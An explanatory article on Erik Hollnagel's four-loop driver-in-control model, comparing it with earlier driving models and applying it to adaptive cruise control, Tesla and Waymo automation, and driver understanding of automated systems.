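# Erik Hollnagel's driver-in-control model and vehicle automation

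## Hollnagel's idea of control and earlier models of driving

The driver-in-control model treats the driver and the car as one system, kept on course by four control loops that run at the same time. *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* (Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, 2003) presented it as an aid for engineers who develop and test driver assistance and automated driving. Arne Nåbo worked at Saab Automobile, whose project produced the model, and Ian Lau worked at General Motors. Engineers can use the model to identify which part of driving a new function should support or take over, and then to look for side effects in the other parts. The model is qualitative, so it can't be used to calculate a steering angle or a braking distance.

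Erik Hollnagel, then at Linköping University in Sweden, had spent the previous decade working on models of how people control complex technical processes. He later turned to safety management and helped found resilience engineering, which studies how organisations cope with events nobody planned for.

### Driver and car as one system

The model grew out of cognitive systems engineering, which Hollnagel developed with the American researcher David Woods. As Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues explain in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026), cognitive systems engineers take people and machines together and describe what the whole does. In an airliner, the whole is both pilots, the autopilot and the other aircraft systems. In a car, it is the joint driver-vehicle system, which consists of the driver, the car and any automated functions the car has. Earlier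 research on people at work usually treated the person, the machine and the interface between them separately.

Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a set gap to the car ahead, shows why it matters whether we study the driver alone or the driver and car as a joint system. When it slows the car behind a lorry, an observer who studies only the driver sees a person sitting still. An observer of the joint system sees that the gap stayed constant, and can then find out which part kept it and whether the driver knew.

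Hollnagel took much of this outlook from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who wanted researchers to study thinking in ordinary surroundings and warned them against relying too heavily on the picture of the mind as an information processor. Cognitive systems engineers therefore work from observable performance and avoid constructs such as "mental workload" and "situation awareness". However, an engineer may learn little from a description at this level about why a particular driver failed to notice a cyclist.

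Hollnagel and two colleagues define control by its results. A joint driver-vehicle system is in control if unexpected conditions do not arise, or if it can avoid their unwanted outcomes when they do. A driver who skids on ice and recovers has therefore stayed in control. Read literally, the definition also covers a reckless driver on an empty road who meets nothing unexpected. But they explain it more narrowly, requiring that the system be able to prevent such conditions, which excludes a driver who is merely lucky.

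Control engineers have two basic ways of keeping a process on target. Feedback control, also called closed-loop control, corrects a deviation after it has been measured, as when a driver sees the car drifting towards the lane marking and steers back. Feedforward control, or open-loop control, acts on an expectation before any deviation appears, as when a driver sees a sign for a sharp bend and slows down while the road is still straight. Feedforward avoids the delay inherent in feedback, but it depends on a correct prediction of the road ahead, which feedback does not need. If a bend has iced over since last week, a driver who enters it at the speed that was suitable then will be going too fast, and can correct the resulting skid only through feedback.

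### The Contextual Control Model

Hollnagel had already put these ideas into a general model, the Contextual Control Model (COCOM), which he published in 1993, ten years before the driving paper. Its core is a cycle adapted from Neisser's account of perception. A person's or team's current understanding of the situation leads to an action. The action, together with outside disturbances, produces events. Those events and the feedback they bring change the understanding, which leads to another action. For example, a driver judges that the car in front is slowing and lifts off the accelerator. The gap starts to open, but a van pulls into it. The driver now sees a different situation and brakes.

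Hollnagel meant the cycle as an alternative to models that treat decision-making as a fixed series of steps. In his view, people construct the sequence as they go. *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* (Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, 2001) describes people as drawing on a set of possible actions and a set of "templates". The possible actions are those that the person is able to carry out and that make sense in the present context. The templates are the plans, procedures and rules of thumb that guide the choice among those actions. For a driver, changing down a gear is a possible action, and the routine for joining a motorway is a template.

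How orderly the construction is can vary, and Hollnagel treated the variation as a continuum running from a high degree of control to almost none. He marked four regions on it, the control modes. Woltjer and colleagues summarise the criteria that he and Woods gave for telling them apart:

| Control mode | Number of goals | Time felt to be available | Evaluation of outcomes | Choice of next action |
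|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | From models and predictions |
| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | From plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Concrete | From habit and association |
| Scrambled | One | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |

A driver on her way to an airport with an hour to spare has strategic control. She keeps the flight, the fuel and the parking in mind, predicts from the day of the week that the motorway will be congested near the city, and chooses another road. She occasionally checks her progress against her prediction. When an accident ahead delays her by half an hour, her control becomes tactical. She stops predicting and follows the plan she knows, with the usual exit and the usual car park, checking that each step has worked. Her control becomes opportunistic when she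 finds the exit closed by roadworks. She now has barely enough time, and catching the flight competes with staying out of trouble in dense traffic. She responds to whatever stands out, such as a gap in the next lane or a taxi that is probably heading for the terminal, and notices only whether her last move got her forward. When the taxi brakes hard, her control becomes scrambled. She has no time and only one goal, to avoid hitting the taxi, and she brakes, swerves and releases the brake in no particular order.

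In this account, control depends mainly on how much time a person feels is available. According to Stanton and colleagues, a wrong action in the scrambled mode uses up time and moves the goal further away, which increases the panic. A right action brings the goal nearer, so the person feels less rushed and control improves. How much time a person feels they have depends on the actual time available, how fast the process changes, the person's competence, support from others and the design of the interface. Control normally moves between neighbouring modes, an order that Stanton and colleagues tested on teams running a simulated gas network, but it can fall directly from tactical to scrambled.

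A higher mode in the table is not always better. Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues, in *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, stress that the mode has to suit the context, and that someone who misjudges the available time can choose a mode that is too high or too low. For example, a driver who starts comparing routes in the last hundred metres before a junction is attempting strategic control with too little time for it. Some of the criteria are also harder to apply than others. When Woltjer and colleagues classified flight crews, they did not use the number of goals as a primary indicator, because they found it hard to define in observable terms.

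COCOM has a single cycle with a single mode, which is awkward for driving. The woman in the example may hold her lane well while her plan for reaching the airport fails, and there is then no good way to say whether she is in the tactical or the opportunistic mode. Researchers who split driving into levels had been dealing with a version of this problem for years.

### Three earlier accounts of driving

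In 1938 the psychologist James Gibson and his co-author Laurence Crooks described driving in terms of a "field of safe travel", which consists of all the paths the car could take without obstruction at a given moment. The field moves with the car, bends with the road, and narrows when a parked lorry or an oncoming car cuts into it. Gibson and Crooks insisted that it exists in the world whether or not the driver is aware of it. The driver steers by perception, keeping the car headed into the middle of the field. This dynamic account suited the emptier roads of its day, when keeping a car on its path took effort, but it explains much less about why the driver is on a particular road.

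In 1977 Duane McRuer and colleagues, who came from control engineering, described a hierarchy of navigation, guidance and control. Navigation is choosing a route. Guidance covers questions such as whether to overtake and along what path, given the oncoming traffic. Control is using the steering wheel, accelerator and brakes to follow that path accurately enough. They also distinguished ways of steering by how much feedback each involves. In "precognitive" control the driver knows the situation so well that an open-loop command produces exactly the desired movement. In "pursuit" control a feedforward command produces most of the movement, and feedback corrects the remaining error during the same manoeuvre.

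The Dutch psychologist John Michon gave the division its best-known form in 1985, having used a version of it since 1971. His strategic level covers planning, the tactical level covers manoeuvres, and the operational level covers handling the car. Salvucci (2006), in *Modeling Driver Behavior*, describes operational processes as manipulating the controls for stable driving, and tactical processes as governing safe interaction with other vehicles and the surroundings. Two of Michon's labels, "strategic" and "tactical", are also names of COCOM modes, which can cause confusion. Michon uses "strategic" for a kind of task, whereas Hollnagel uses it for the quality of someone's control over a task. A driver can therefore plan a route, which is a strategic task for Michon, while in Hollnagel's scrambled mode.

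Michon's larger purpose was to bring driver research closer to cognitive psychology. He proposed to model the driver as a production system, a computer program built from rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that".

### Task lists and the switching of control

Hollnagel and colleagues first criticise task analysis, which breaks an activity down into its component tasks. In 1970 McKnight and Adams listed some 1,700 subtasks of driving. Such a list has to be organised, usually as a hierarchy, but Hollnagel and colleagues find the hierarchy insufficient too. They argue that driving happens in time and that a model has to represent time, which in their view rules out every model based on classification or traditional task analysis.

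They are right that a list of subtasks fails as a model, because it does not explain how a late departure leads to a risky overtaking manoeuvre. But their conclusion is too sweeping, since such a list can still be used to build a model. Michon and Kuiken (1992), in *Generic Intelligent Driver Support*, called the work of McKnight and Adams a landmark that researchers had long undervalued, and made it a starting point for formal models of driver behaviour. *Hierarchical task analysis of driving* describes it as the only systematic and exhaustive analysis quoted in the literature of the time. The European project that Michon and Kuiken described aimed to build an electronic "co-driver". It stored detailed scenarios for manoeuvres such as overtaking and merging, with an acceptable range for each variable, and continually compared them with what the driver was doing. Such a system can account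 for time well enough, even though it is based on a task analysis.

The objection to levels goes deeper. Once a model has two or more of them, its makers must explain how control gets from one to another. Michon had written that a comprehensive model needs a structure that "enables control to switch from one level to the other" at the right moments. Hollnagel and colleagues infer that control, on this view, sits on only one level at a time. They find the same limitation in Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour, which separates practised routines from the following of rules and from reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Against all this they set two criteria for a useful model of driving:

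- It must allow control to exist on several levels simultaneously.
- It must describe the driver and the car as a joint system.

Their example of simultaneous control is a driver who maintains lane position, overtakes and occasionally checks the fuel and arrival time. They argue for treating the driver and car as a joint system because some automated functions in modern cars can take control under certain conditions, while others run in the background alongside the driver's actions.

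Michon's sentence partly supports the criticism, since control that has to switch to a level was presumably somewhere else before. But for someone who thinks in computer programs, "control" can mean whichever procedure is running, and a program can suspend one goal while it works on another without losing the first. *Driver Models: How They Move*, Michon's 1988 paper in Haight, Hauer and colleagues (1988), *Contributions of the Invited Speakers*, supports this interpretation. It describes a driver who is looking for an exit, "meanwhile" attends to the car in front, overtakes it, and then resumes the search where it had stopped. Michon used the example against behaviourist models, which he thought had no room for the word "meanwhile". So he did allow a driver to keep several goals at once. But he did not clearly allow, at least in this example, for the driver to go on looking for the exit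 while overtaking, which is the case Hollnagel cares about.

In the 1988 paper, Michon called the three levels an elementary task analysis, convenient for dividing driver research into manageable areas. He criticised two colleagues for building them into a process model as if each level were a separate processing unit. Hollnagel and colleagues are therefore partly criticising a use of the scheme that Michon himself had rejected.

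The idea that parts of the driving task run simultaneously was not new in 2003 either. McRuer and colleagues had written that navigation, guidance and control go on simultaneously with visual search, recognition and monitoring. Read strictly, this means that the three phases run at the same time as the driver's perceptual work, but not necessarily at the same time as one another. But they also described navigation as something that a driver accomplishes through a series of guidance and control operations, so it presumably continues while those are under way. The 2003 paper lists McRuer among those who saw driving as a combination or hierarchy of tasks, but does not discuss this precedent.

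It remains disputed whether human drivers attend to several tasks at once or switch between them. Salvucci describes tasks that the driver must integrate and interleave, but a person who alternates quickly between the road and the route may look much like one who attends to both at once, so observing ordinary driving will not easily settle the question. With automation, more than one part of the joint system can exercise control. While adaptive cruise control holds the gap, the driver can choose a different exit, so control exists on two levels at the same moment, however narrow human attention may be. Michon and Kuiken came close to this idea. Their co-driver was to combine navigation, collision avoidance and support for speed and heading, and it had to set priorities when several critical events coincided, but they still modelled the driver and the support system separately. The case for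 requiring a model to describe simultaneous control is therefore strongest if one already accepts that the model should describe the joint system.

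## The four control loops of the driver-in-control model

Hollnagel and colleagues wanted a model that accounts for simultaneous control, so they describe driving as four loops that run at the same time, each forming one layer of the model. Tracking maintains the car's speed, distance and lane position. Regulating sets those speeds and positions and carries out manoeuvres. Monitoring involves following the state of the car and the traffic and making plans, and targeting sets the destination.

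Together, the four loops must keep the joint driver-vehicle system in control by preventing unexpected conditions or avoiding their unwanted outcomes. Preventing these conditions requires feedforward control, while recovering from them relies mostly on feedback. The system therefore needs both, and the loops differ in how they combine feedforward and feedback.

Whether an outcome is unwanted depends on what one expects of the drive. Hollnagel and colleagues distinguish the act of driving, which is to drive well, from its purpose, which is to achieve a goal. They associate the act with safety and the purpose with efficiency. Someone who drives faultlessly to the wrong town has controlled the act but not the purpose. A courier who delivers on time after running two red lights has controlled only the purpose. Tracking and regulating mainly serve the act, and targeting mainly serves the purpose,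 although Hollnagel and colleagues do not assign the loops to either. Monitoring serves both, since a driver who reads the road signs learns about both the exit and the sharp bend before it.

### What each loop does

All four loops use the same basic cycle of intentions, actions and outcomes. They differ in the type of control and in their timing, which Hollnagel and colleagues summarise as follows:

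| Layer | Type of control | Attention needed | How often it occurs | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Goal setting (feedforward) | High, concentrated | Seldom, mostly before the journey | Short (minutes) |
| Monitoring | Condition monitoring (feedback and feedforward) | Low for the car, high for traffic and hazards | Intermittent but regular for the car, continuous for traffic and hazards | 10 minutes to the whole journey |
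| Regulating | Anticipatory (feedback and feedforward) | High for uncommon manoeuvres | Very often in town, moderately often in the country | 1 second to 1 minute |
| Tracking | Compensatory (feedback) | None | Continuously | Under 1 second |

The durations in this column measure different things. Tracking's "under 1 second" must be the time for a single correction, because tracking continues throughout a drive. Monitoring's "10 minutes to the whole journey" is how long the monitoring lasts. The column therefore doesn't show how quickly each loop has to respond.

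**Tracking** starts from target values, such as a speed of 80 km/h or a certain gap to the car ahead, and compares them with the measured values. The only decision is the size and direction of the correction. The result is a movement of the steering wheel or pedals, or of their automatic equivalents, and regulating can use the outcome as feedback. According to the paper's text, skilled drivers do this without paying much attention. The paper's table lists tracking as needing no attention and omits the word "skilled", so neither description fits a learner who has to think about the steering.

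Whether tracking uses feedback alone is also debatable. McRuer and colleagues had described experienced drivers steering into a familiar bend with a movement prepared in advance. In the driver-in-control model, this anticipation has to come from regulating, which would give tracking a target position that changes as the road curves.

In the **regulating** loop, the driver takes a plan from monitoring, such as getting past a lorry before the next junction, and chooses a target speed, a path and a position among other road users. These choices become the target values for tracking. One manoeuvre can involve several tracking loops at once. When overtaking, for example, the driver has to manage speed, steering and the distance to two or three other vehicles. Regulating requires attention. The table lists the demand as high for uncommon manoeuvres but has no entry for common ones, such as an ordinary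 lane change.

The text and table differ most clearly on the type of control in regulating, which is mostly feedback with some anticipation in the text but mainly "anticipatory" in the table. The table fits overtaking better, since the driver must predict before pulling out whether the oncoming car will leave enough room. The text fits parking, where the driver can reverse slowly and correct as they go. The mix probably depends on the manoeuvre, which a single label for the whole layer doesn't show.

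**Monitoring** has the most varied input. It receives the destination and driving criteria from targeting. It also uses information about the car's condition, location and remaining fuel, and about traffic flow, hazards, direction signs, warnings and restrictions such as speed limits. The joint system uses this input to form a plan. For example, the driver may decide to leave at the next exit, or to slow down for the next few kilometres because a sign warns of ice. Regulating then turns the plan into manoeuvres. Hollnagel and colleagues write that tracking also uses these plans, but they describe regulating as the source of tracking's goals, so it is unclear whether a plan can bypass regulating.

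The table divides monitoring into two types because a driver can check the fuel gauge now and then with little effort but has to watch a busy junction continuously.

**Targeting** sets the destination and the criteria for the drive, such as arriving by six o'clock or avoiding the motorway. Its inputs are the driver's reason for travelling and a general assessment of the situation. Control is feedforward, because the driver commits to a goal long before there is any result to measure. The duration is given as minutes in the table but as often an extended period in the text. Both can be right if the first is the time taken to choose the goal and the second is the time spent pursuing it.

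Drivers check their progress towards the destination with rough estimates, such as how far they still have to go. Hollnagel and colleagues suggest counting these checks as monitoring when the driver makes them regularly. Many things can trigger irregular checks, including the time, a landmark or sudden unease about where one is. The boundary between monitoring and targeting therefore depends on the driver's habits. A glance at the clock belongs to monitoring if the driver checks it at every exit, but may belong to targeting if the driver looked because they felt lost. The two would be hard to tell apart in a video of the drive.

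### How the loops connect

Goals and objectives pass from higher layers to lower ones, and feedback usually passes back up. To avoid clutter, the paper's diagram omits the feedback links between loops and the points where unexpected events enter. A reader who knows the model only from the diagram could easily think that control runs only from the top down.

Control is effective only when the joint system is in control on all four layers at once. The links between the loops matter as much as the loops themselves. Woltjer and colleagues applied the general form of the model to flight crews in a simulator and saw links fail in both directions. Some crews made a decision at the monitoring layer that never led to any action on the lower layers. Others noticed something while tracking or regulating but did not follow it up in their plans.

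Because the loops are linked, a disturbance in one can spread to others. Hollnagel and colleagues give two examples. A new destination or arrival time changes the driver's plans and actions and may lead to riskier manoeuvres. An active safety system that intervenes in tracking also affects regulating, and may affect monitoring if the disturbance is large.

A man is driving to a railway station to collect his daughter, whose train is due at 18:00. At 17:20 he has 40 km to go and is following a lorry at 80 km/h, with a gap of two seconds, or about 44 metres. At that speed he will arrive at 17:50, ten minutes early. Then his daughter calls to say she caught an earlier train and will be there at 17:45.

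The change begins in targeting, with a new arrival time. In monitoring, the driver works out that he will now be five minutes late and would have to average 96 km/h to be on time. He had planned to stay behind the lorry, but now he plans to overtake. He starts looking for breaks in the oncoming traffic, which leaves less attention for the road surface. In regulating, he moves up to one second behind the lorry, about 22 metres, to be ready for a break. Tracking continues as before, with a different target value.

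If the lorry brakes now, the driver has half the time to respond that he had a minute ago. The tracking loop still works, holding a gap of 22 metres as accurately as it held 44. An engineer who measured only how steadily the car kept its distance would therefore find nothing wrong. The danger came from the higher-level targeting loop, and an engineer using the model would know to look there.

The driver pulls out, passes the lorry and steers back in too sharply on a wet road. The rear of the car begins to slide, and the stability system brakes individual wheels to stop it. The car is slowing and turning in ways he did not command, so the disturbance reaches the regulating loop. He gives up the speed he was aiming for and concentrates on settling the car in its lane. If the slide was bad enough, the disturbance also reaches the monitoring loop. He begins to watch for standing water and drops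 the idea of overtaking the next lorry.

Hollnagel and colleagues trace the upward spread only as far as monitoring. Woltjer and colleagues describe the general form of the model, in which feedback from the lower layers can also change the goals at the top. For example, the man might decide he would rather be late and ask his daughter to wait in the café.

The stability system is part of the joint system, so this disturbance came partly from inside it. The braking was a correction at the level of tracking, but it interfered with a manoeuvre already under way at the level of regulating. It is also hard to decide whether the joint system stayed in control. It met the definition of control because it avoided the unwanted outcome, but it did not meet the requirement that all four loops be in control together, because tracking failed for a moment. Applying the definition to the whole episode and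 the requirement to each instant would reconcile the two, but the paper does not specify how long a loop has to fail before the failure counts.

In *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, Lundberg and Johansson (2020) use the similar case of one cyclist overtaking another to show that the rider needs a different kind of knowledge at each layer. For tracking, she only has to sense that the bicycle is deviating from its line, while for regulating she has to know that her grip is close to failing before she has reached the speed she wanted, and that the cause is a slippery road. They add that decisions can occur on all layers at the same time, in no fixed order. At best, an analyst can then trace a loss of control from a slip in tracking up to the failure of an overall goal.

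### Layers, control modes and the Extended Control Model

Hollnagel and colleagues introduce the four loops as "modes or levels of control". This wording is confusing because "control modes" means something else in COCOM, Hollnagel's earlier model. COCOM's modes, which range from strategic down to scrambled, describe how well the joint system is controlling something, whereas the loops identify what it is controlling, such as its lane position or its route.

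The woman who was driving to the airport is better described layer by layer. Her tracking was in good order, but her planning had become opportunistic. This description gives each layer its own mode, which works less well for the lower layers because the modes differ in how many goals a person has and how carefully they evaluate outcomes. Neither criterion means much for a steering correction that takes less than a second and no thought. Woltjer and colleagues instead assigned a mode to the way a crew handled a whole activity, such as managing the engines after a bird strike, and described what happened between the layers separately.

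In 2005 Hollnagel and Woods extended the four-loop scheme to any field as the Extended Control Model (ECOM). It has the same four layers, each a loop much like COCOM's cycle. Woltjer and colleagues illustrate the layers with an airliner. Heading for the destination is targeting, following the flight path is monitoring, deciding to reduce speed further ahead is regulating, and adjusting the speed is tracking.

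Hollnagel and Woods considered it crucial that the model have several layers, but the exact number was not. The driving paper had also offered its four layers as a starting point. Woltjer and colleagues tried versions with three and five layers before they agreed on four, and in a later experiment they divided planning into long-term and short-term. Lundberg and Johansson tentatively split targeting into one level for overall goals and another for the trade-offs between them. Their split would suit the man on his way to the station, who kept his destination but changed how he weighed punctuality against safety.

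The analyst's freedom to choose the number of layers makes the requirement of control on every layer less definite. Each added layer is another place where control can fail, so a drive that meets the requirement with three layers might not meet it with five.

### What a qualitative model leaves out

The driver-in-control model has no equations, thresholds or rates. Hollnagel and colleagues intended it as a description of the joint system, but they allow engineers to fit numerical models inside it for particular functions of tracking or regulating. For the gap behind the lorry, an engineer could use a simple following rule:

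acceleration = *k*₁ × (actual gap − target gap) + *k*₂ × (lorry's speed − car's speed)

The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the car responds. Suppose *k*₁ is 0.05 per second squared, again an invented figure, and both vehicles are travelling at 80 km/h, 44 metres apart. With a target gap of 44 metres, the acceleration is zero. When the regulating loop shortens the target to 22 metres, the rule gives 0.05 × 22 = 1.1 metres per second squared, and the car moves closer to the vehicle ahead. The four-loop model identifies where the target gap comes from, but it does not include the constants or a formula for how much the gap shrinks when a driver is five minutes late.

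Similarly, a "large" disturbance may reach the monitoring loop, but the paper gives no measure of size. Two engineers could therefore disagree about whether a particular skid should have changed the driver's plans, and the model offers no way to settle it.

The model also does not explain why drivers choose their goals. In *Improving the Evaluation Process for Active Safety Functions*, Ljung Aust (2012) follows the traffic researcher Oliver Carsten in classing it as descriptive. He writes that descriptive models generally lack predictive elements, which makes it hard to conclude from them how a change in a driver's motivation or ability would affect performance or risk. Another father might have accepted being five minutes late. That choice belongs to the targeting loop, but the model cannot predict who will make it. Ljung Aust still regarded driving as a form of process control and wanted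 to combine that view with an account of motivation.

The model's limited treatment of time is more awkward, because Hollnagel and colleagues had rejected other models for failing to represent it. Each loop has a typical duration, and a change in one layer leads to later changes in others. But Lundberg and Johansson find that ECOM lacks a framework for modelling how events develop over time, which an analyst needs to describe a particular episode. They devised a notation, the Score, that places moments of perception, decision and action on a timeline, each at its own level. For the drive to the station, an analyst could use it to mark when the man took the call, decided to overtake and pulled out, and to check whether the stability system had begun to brake before he noticed the slide.

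## What the model implies for driver assistance and driverless cars

### Automation on each layer

In their 2003 paper, Hollnagel and colleagues also rate the extent of automation on each layer as high for tracking, medium for regulating, and low for monitoring and targeting. They do not say whether the ratings describe the cars of 2003 or what they thought engineers could eventually automate. Either way, the ratings provide a baseline for judging today's cars.

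Many cars now combine adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car in its lane. Lintern and Zhang (2024), in *Work domain modeling of human-automation interaction for in-vehicle automation*, describe versions in the Tesla Model 3 and the Cadillac CT6 that also change lanes once the driver signals. The driver must first check that the lane is clear, so the driver decides on the manoeuvre and the car carries it out. Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta took over more of the decisions. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, quote instructions in which Tesla told early users that the car would change lanes, choose forks to follow the planned route, and turn left and right. Tesla also told them in these instructions to pay constant attention, because the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

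Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that they give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

| Layer | Rating in 2003 | Assisted car with a supervising driver | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Low | Driver sets the destination | Passenger sets the destination, company decides where the cars may go |
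| Monitoring | Low | Sensors watch the traffic, driver must notice whatever they miss | Car, with help from remote staff |
| Regulating | Medium | Ranges from holding a set speed to making turns | Car |
| Tracking | High | Car, while the system is on | Car |

The rating for monitoring is badly out of date for the driverless taxi but still roughly right for the assisted car, where the driver has to watch everything even if the car does most of the steering. In his lecture slides *Human factors in control*, Hollnagel (2023) writes that people are good at anticipatory control and technology is good at compensatory control. That would explain why tracking, the compensatory layer, was automated first. But a taxi that turns across oncoming traffic has to predict what the other cars will do, so machines are no longer limited to compensatory control.

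### Assessing adaptive cruise control layer by layer

Hollnagel and colleagues propose that engineers first assess a new function on the layer it serves, then consider its possible effects on the other layers. They expect this to give a more detailed result than evaluating only overall driving performance. They give navigation support and "a new type of ACC" (adaptive cruise control) as examples, but don't work through either.

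Lintern and Zhang observe that route information mainly helps the driver plan, but also encourages moving into the correct lane before an exit. A navigation aid that announces the exit late would therefore cause problems on the regulating layer, even if the route was perfect.

Adaptive cruise control mainly supports tracking. Suppose a driver on a motorway sets it to 110 km/h with a gap of two seconds. The car comes up behind another doing 90 km/h, slows to match it, and follows at 50 metres. To assess it on the tracking layer, an engineer would measure how closely the gap stays at 50 metres, how smoothly the car brakes, and how it responds when someone cuts in.

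The effects on regulating are less obvious. The driver didn't choose to travel at 90 km/h. If they had been controlling the speed, they might have noticed the slower car early and moved over at 110 km/h, when the traffic in the next lane was doing 120. Now they have to pull out 30 km/h slower than that traffic rather than 10 km/h slower. The function has worked as designed but has made overtaking harder. It may also have made following safer, since it doesn't creep up on the car ahead as an impatient driver might.

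On the monitoring layer, the driver still has to watch the road surface, the speed limit, the traffic further ahead and the approaching exit. A two-second gap may suit a dry road but not a wet one, and a basic system will not lengthen it. The driver also has to check whether the automation is switched on and whether it has detected the vehicle in front. The 2003 paper rates the attention needed to monitor the car as low, which seems an underestimate when the car's condition includes what its automation is doing.

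A change in targeting can cause problems too. If the driver decides to leave the motorway and follows a lorry onto the slip road, the system slows down with the lorry. When the lorry turns off, a system without map data detects a clear road and accelerates towards 110 km/h. That is still its target speed because only the driver can pass the change of plan down to the system.

When the system hands back control, the driver has to take over tracking at once and choose a speed and gap. Choosing well requires an up-to-date picture of the traffic, which a driver who has stopped watching doesn't have. Suppose the system switches off just as the car ahead begins to brake at 4 metres per second squared. From 90 km/h, that car needs 78 metres to stop. The driver starts 50 metres behind it and so has 128 metres available. If the driver's car holds its speed until the driver brakes, and then slows at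 8 metres per second squared, the outcome depends on the delay:

| Delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | Braking distance | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 50 m | 39 m | 89 m | Stops with 39 m to spare |
| 4 seconds | 100 m | 39 m | 139 m | Hits the car ahead |

Both drivers brake equally hard, so a test of braking skill would not distinguish them. The second driver loses the two seconds at the monitoring layer, looking up and working out what has happened.

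Hollnagel argues in his slides that when automation both detects and corrects deviations, people lose information about what the system is doing, and so lose control. A lane-departure warning, by contrast, leaves the correction to the driver. He also criticises designers for assuming that control passes cleanly between person and machine. In practice, the conditions for a handover are imprecise, and people act in anticipation. For example, a driver who sees signs for roadworks may switch the system off a kilometre early, which avoids a sudden handover.

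### How well drivers understand the automation

Drivers can fill the gaps in a system's monitoring only if they know where the gaps are. *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) combines four studies of what drivers understand about their cars' automation. The largest was a 2018 survey of about 2,100 drivers in Germany, Spain, the United States and China. Respondents reported often using adaptive cruise control and combined speed and steering assistance in conditions the systems were not designed for. These self-reports are weak evidence of how often this happens on the road, but they suggest that many drivers either don't know the systems' limits or disregard them.

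Another of the four studies followed 132 cars in Gothenburg for seven months and included interviews with 12 drivers. The car's displays about its automation sometimes misled drivers, when they contradicted the drivers' own impression of how the system was performing. An engineer therefore can't assume that a clear indicator light solves the monitoring problem.

The remaining two studies put 36 first-time users into cars in which a hidden human driver imitated the automation. In San Francisco, participants thought a system was more capable, and trusted it more, the less it required them to do. In Gothenburg, many participants saw no point in having two automated modes because they believed they had to supervise even in the mode that did not require it. These are opposite mistakes about monitoring. The first can leave nobody watching the road, while the second mainly wastes the benefit of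 the automation.

Suryana and colleagues analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. They found that the systems fell short of drivers' expectations of safety partly because of bad weather and poor infrastructure. Drivers also followed the safety instructions inconsistently, which made it harder to say who was responsible for what the car did. The researchers recruited mostly through Tesla interest groups, and Tesla had selected the Beta users partly by their safety scores. The participants probably knew their cars better than the average owner, so it is hard to attribute their difficulties to ignorance alone.

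Suryana and colleagues also cite earlier research in which long exposure to reliable automation led Tesla drivers to look around like passengers and, in extreme cases, to fall asleep. Testing a function once is therefore not enough in the layer-by-layer procedure, because its effect on monitoring can grow as drivers see that it handles tracking reliably.

### Hollnagel's case for function-centred design

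In 2006 Hollnagel turned from single functions to how manufacturers design whole cars. He objected that they add a function when it becomes feasible, whether or not anyone needs it. This had worked well enough for passive safety, which protects people in a crash, because the problem and the goal were clear. Active safety is harder because it aims to prevent crashes, which can happen in many ways. Manufacturers nevertheless developed adaptive cruise control, lane-departure warnings, attention monitoring and night vision separately. In his view this obscured the overall risk and left the functions competing for the driver's attention.

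Hollnagel argued that human-centred design was no better, because it still sets one part of the system against the other. He wanted designers to start from the function of the joint driver-vehicle system, which is to travel safely and efficiently while staying in control.

Much of Hollnagel's case depends on what counts as the "primary driving task". In 1999 the European Commission defined this task as safely controlling the vehicle through complex traffic, and recommended that on-board controls not interfere with it. Designers usually count holding the lane, speed and gap as primary, and using the phone, radio or navigation system as secondary. Hollnagel argued that the division depends on the technology and traffic of the time. In the 1930s, the only likely secondary task was talking to passengers. By the 1970s, power steering and power brakes had made driving less physically demanding,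 but cars were faster and traffic was denser. Between 1930 and 1990, the number of registered vehicles grew eightfold in the San Francisco Bay Area and 34-fold in Sweden.

By 2006, Hollnagel's account of the primary driving tasks included keeping track of the journey, such as whether one was on time and on the right road. Navigation is then part of driving, and a rule that treats every glance at the map as a distraction is too crude. The rule still has a point, because a driver who looks at a map for three seconds cannot see the road during that time.

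Hollnagel expected functions largely to stop competing once they all served the joint system's control, which seems too optimistic. A lane-departure warning and a collision warning both serve control but can still sound at the same time, and the principle doesn't determine which should come first. Michon and Kuiken's electronic co-driver at least had to set priorities between events.

Others had proposed "workload management functions" for this purpose, which decide when and how the car's other functions may interact with the driver. In 2006 Hollnagel dismissed adaptive interfaces as a technical fix for a problem that designers had created themselves. In *A General Conceptual Framework for Modelling Behavioural Effects of Driver Support Functions* (2007), he and the human-factors researcher Johan Engström defined driver support functions broadly, as everything in the car that supports what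 drivers do, whether or not it has to do with driving. Anti-lock brakes, collision warnings, phones and entertainment all count, and so does workload management, which resolves conflicts between the other functions. The definition follows from the 2006 argument. If the boundary of the driving task keeps moving, a list of functions to assess should not depend on it.

Hollnagel's 2023 slides add a more practical principle, "function congruence", in which designers deliberately give people and machines overlapping functions so that the joint system can redistribute the work as conditions change. Adaptive cruise control already provides some overlap because the driver can brake at any time. But the braking example shows that overlap is of little use if the person has stopped watching.

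His complaint about piecemeal development still has support. Eighteen years later, Lintern and Zhang found that manufacturers appeared to replace human functions wherever the technology allowed. They mapped how each part of an automated car contributes to safety, efficiency and the freedom to do other things, and concluded that automation does not clearly support all three. They based the map on manuals, other documents and their own experience as drivers, so it can reveal gaps in a design but not how often those gaps affect drivers.

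### The layers and the SAE levels

Engineers and regulators mostly describe automation using J3016, a standard from the engineering standards body SAE International. Its levels run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 on its own and Level 2 when combined with automatic steering. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over when asked. At Level 4 nobody needs to take over within those conditions.

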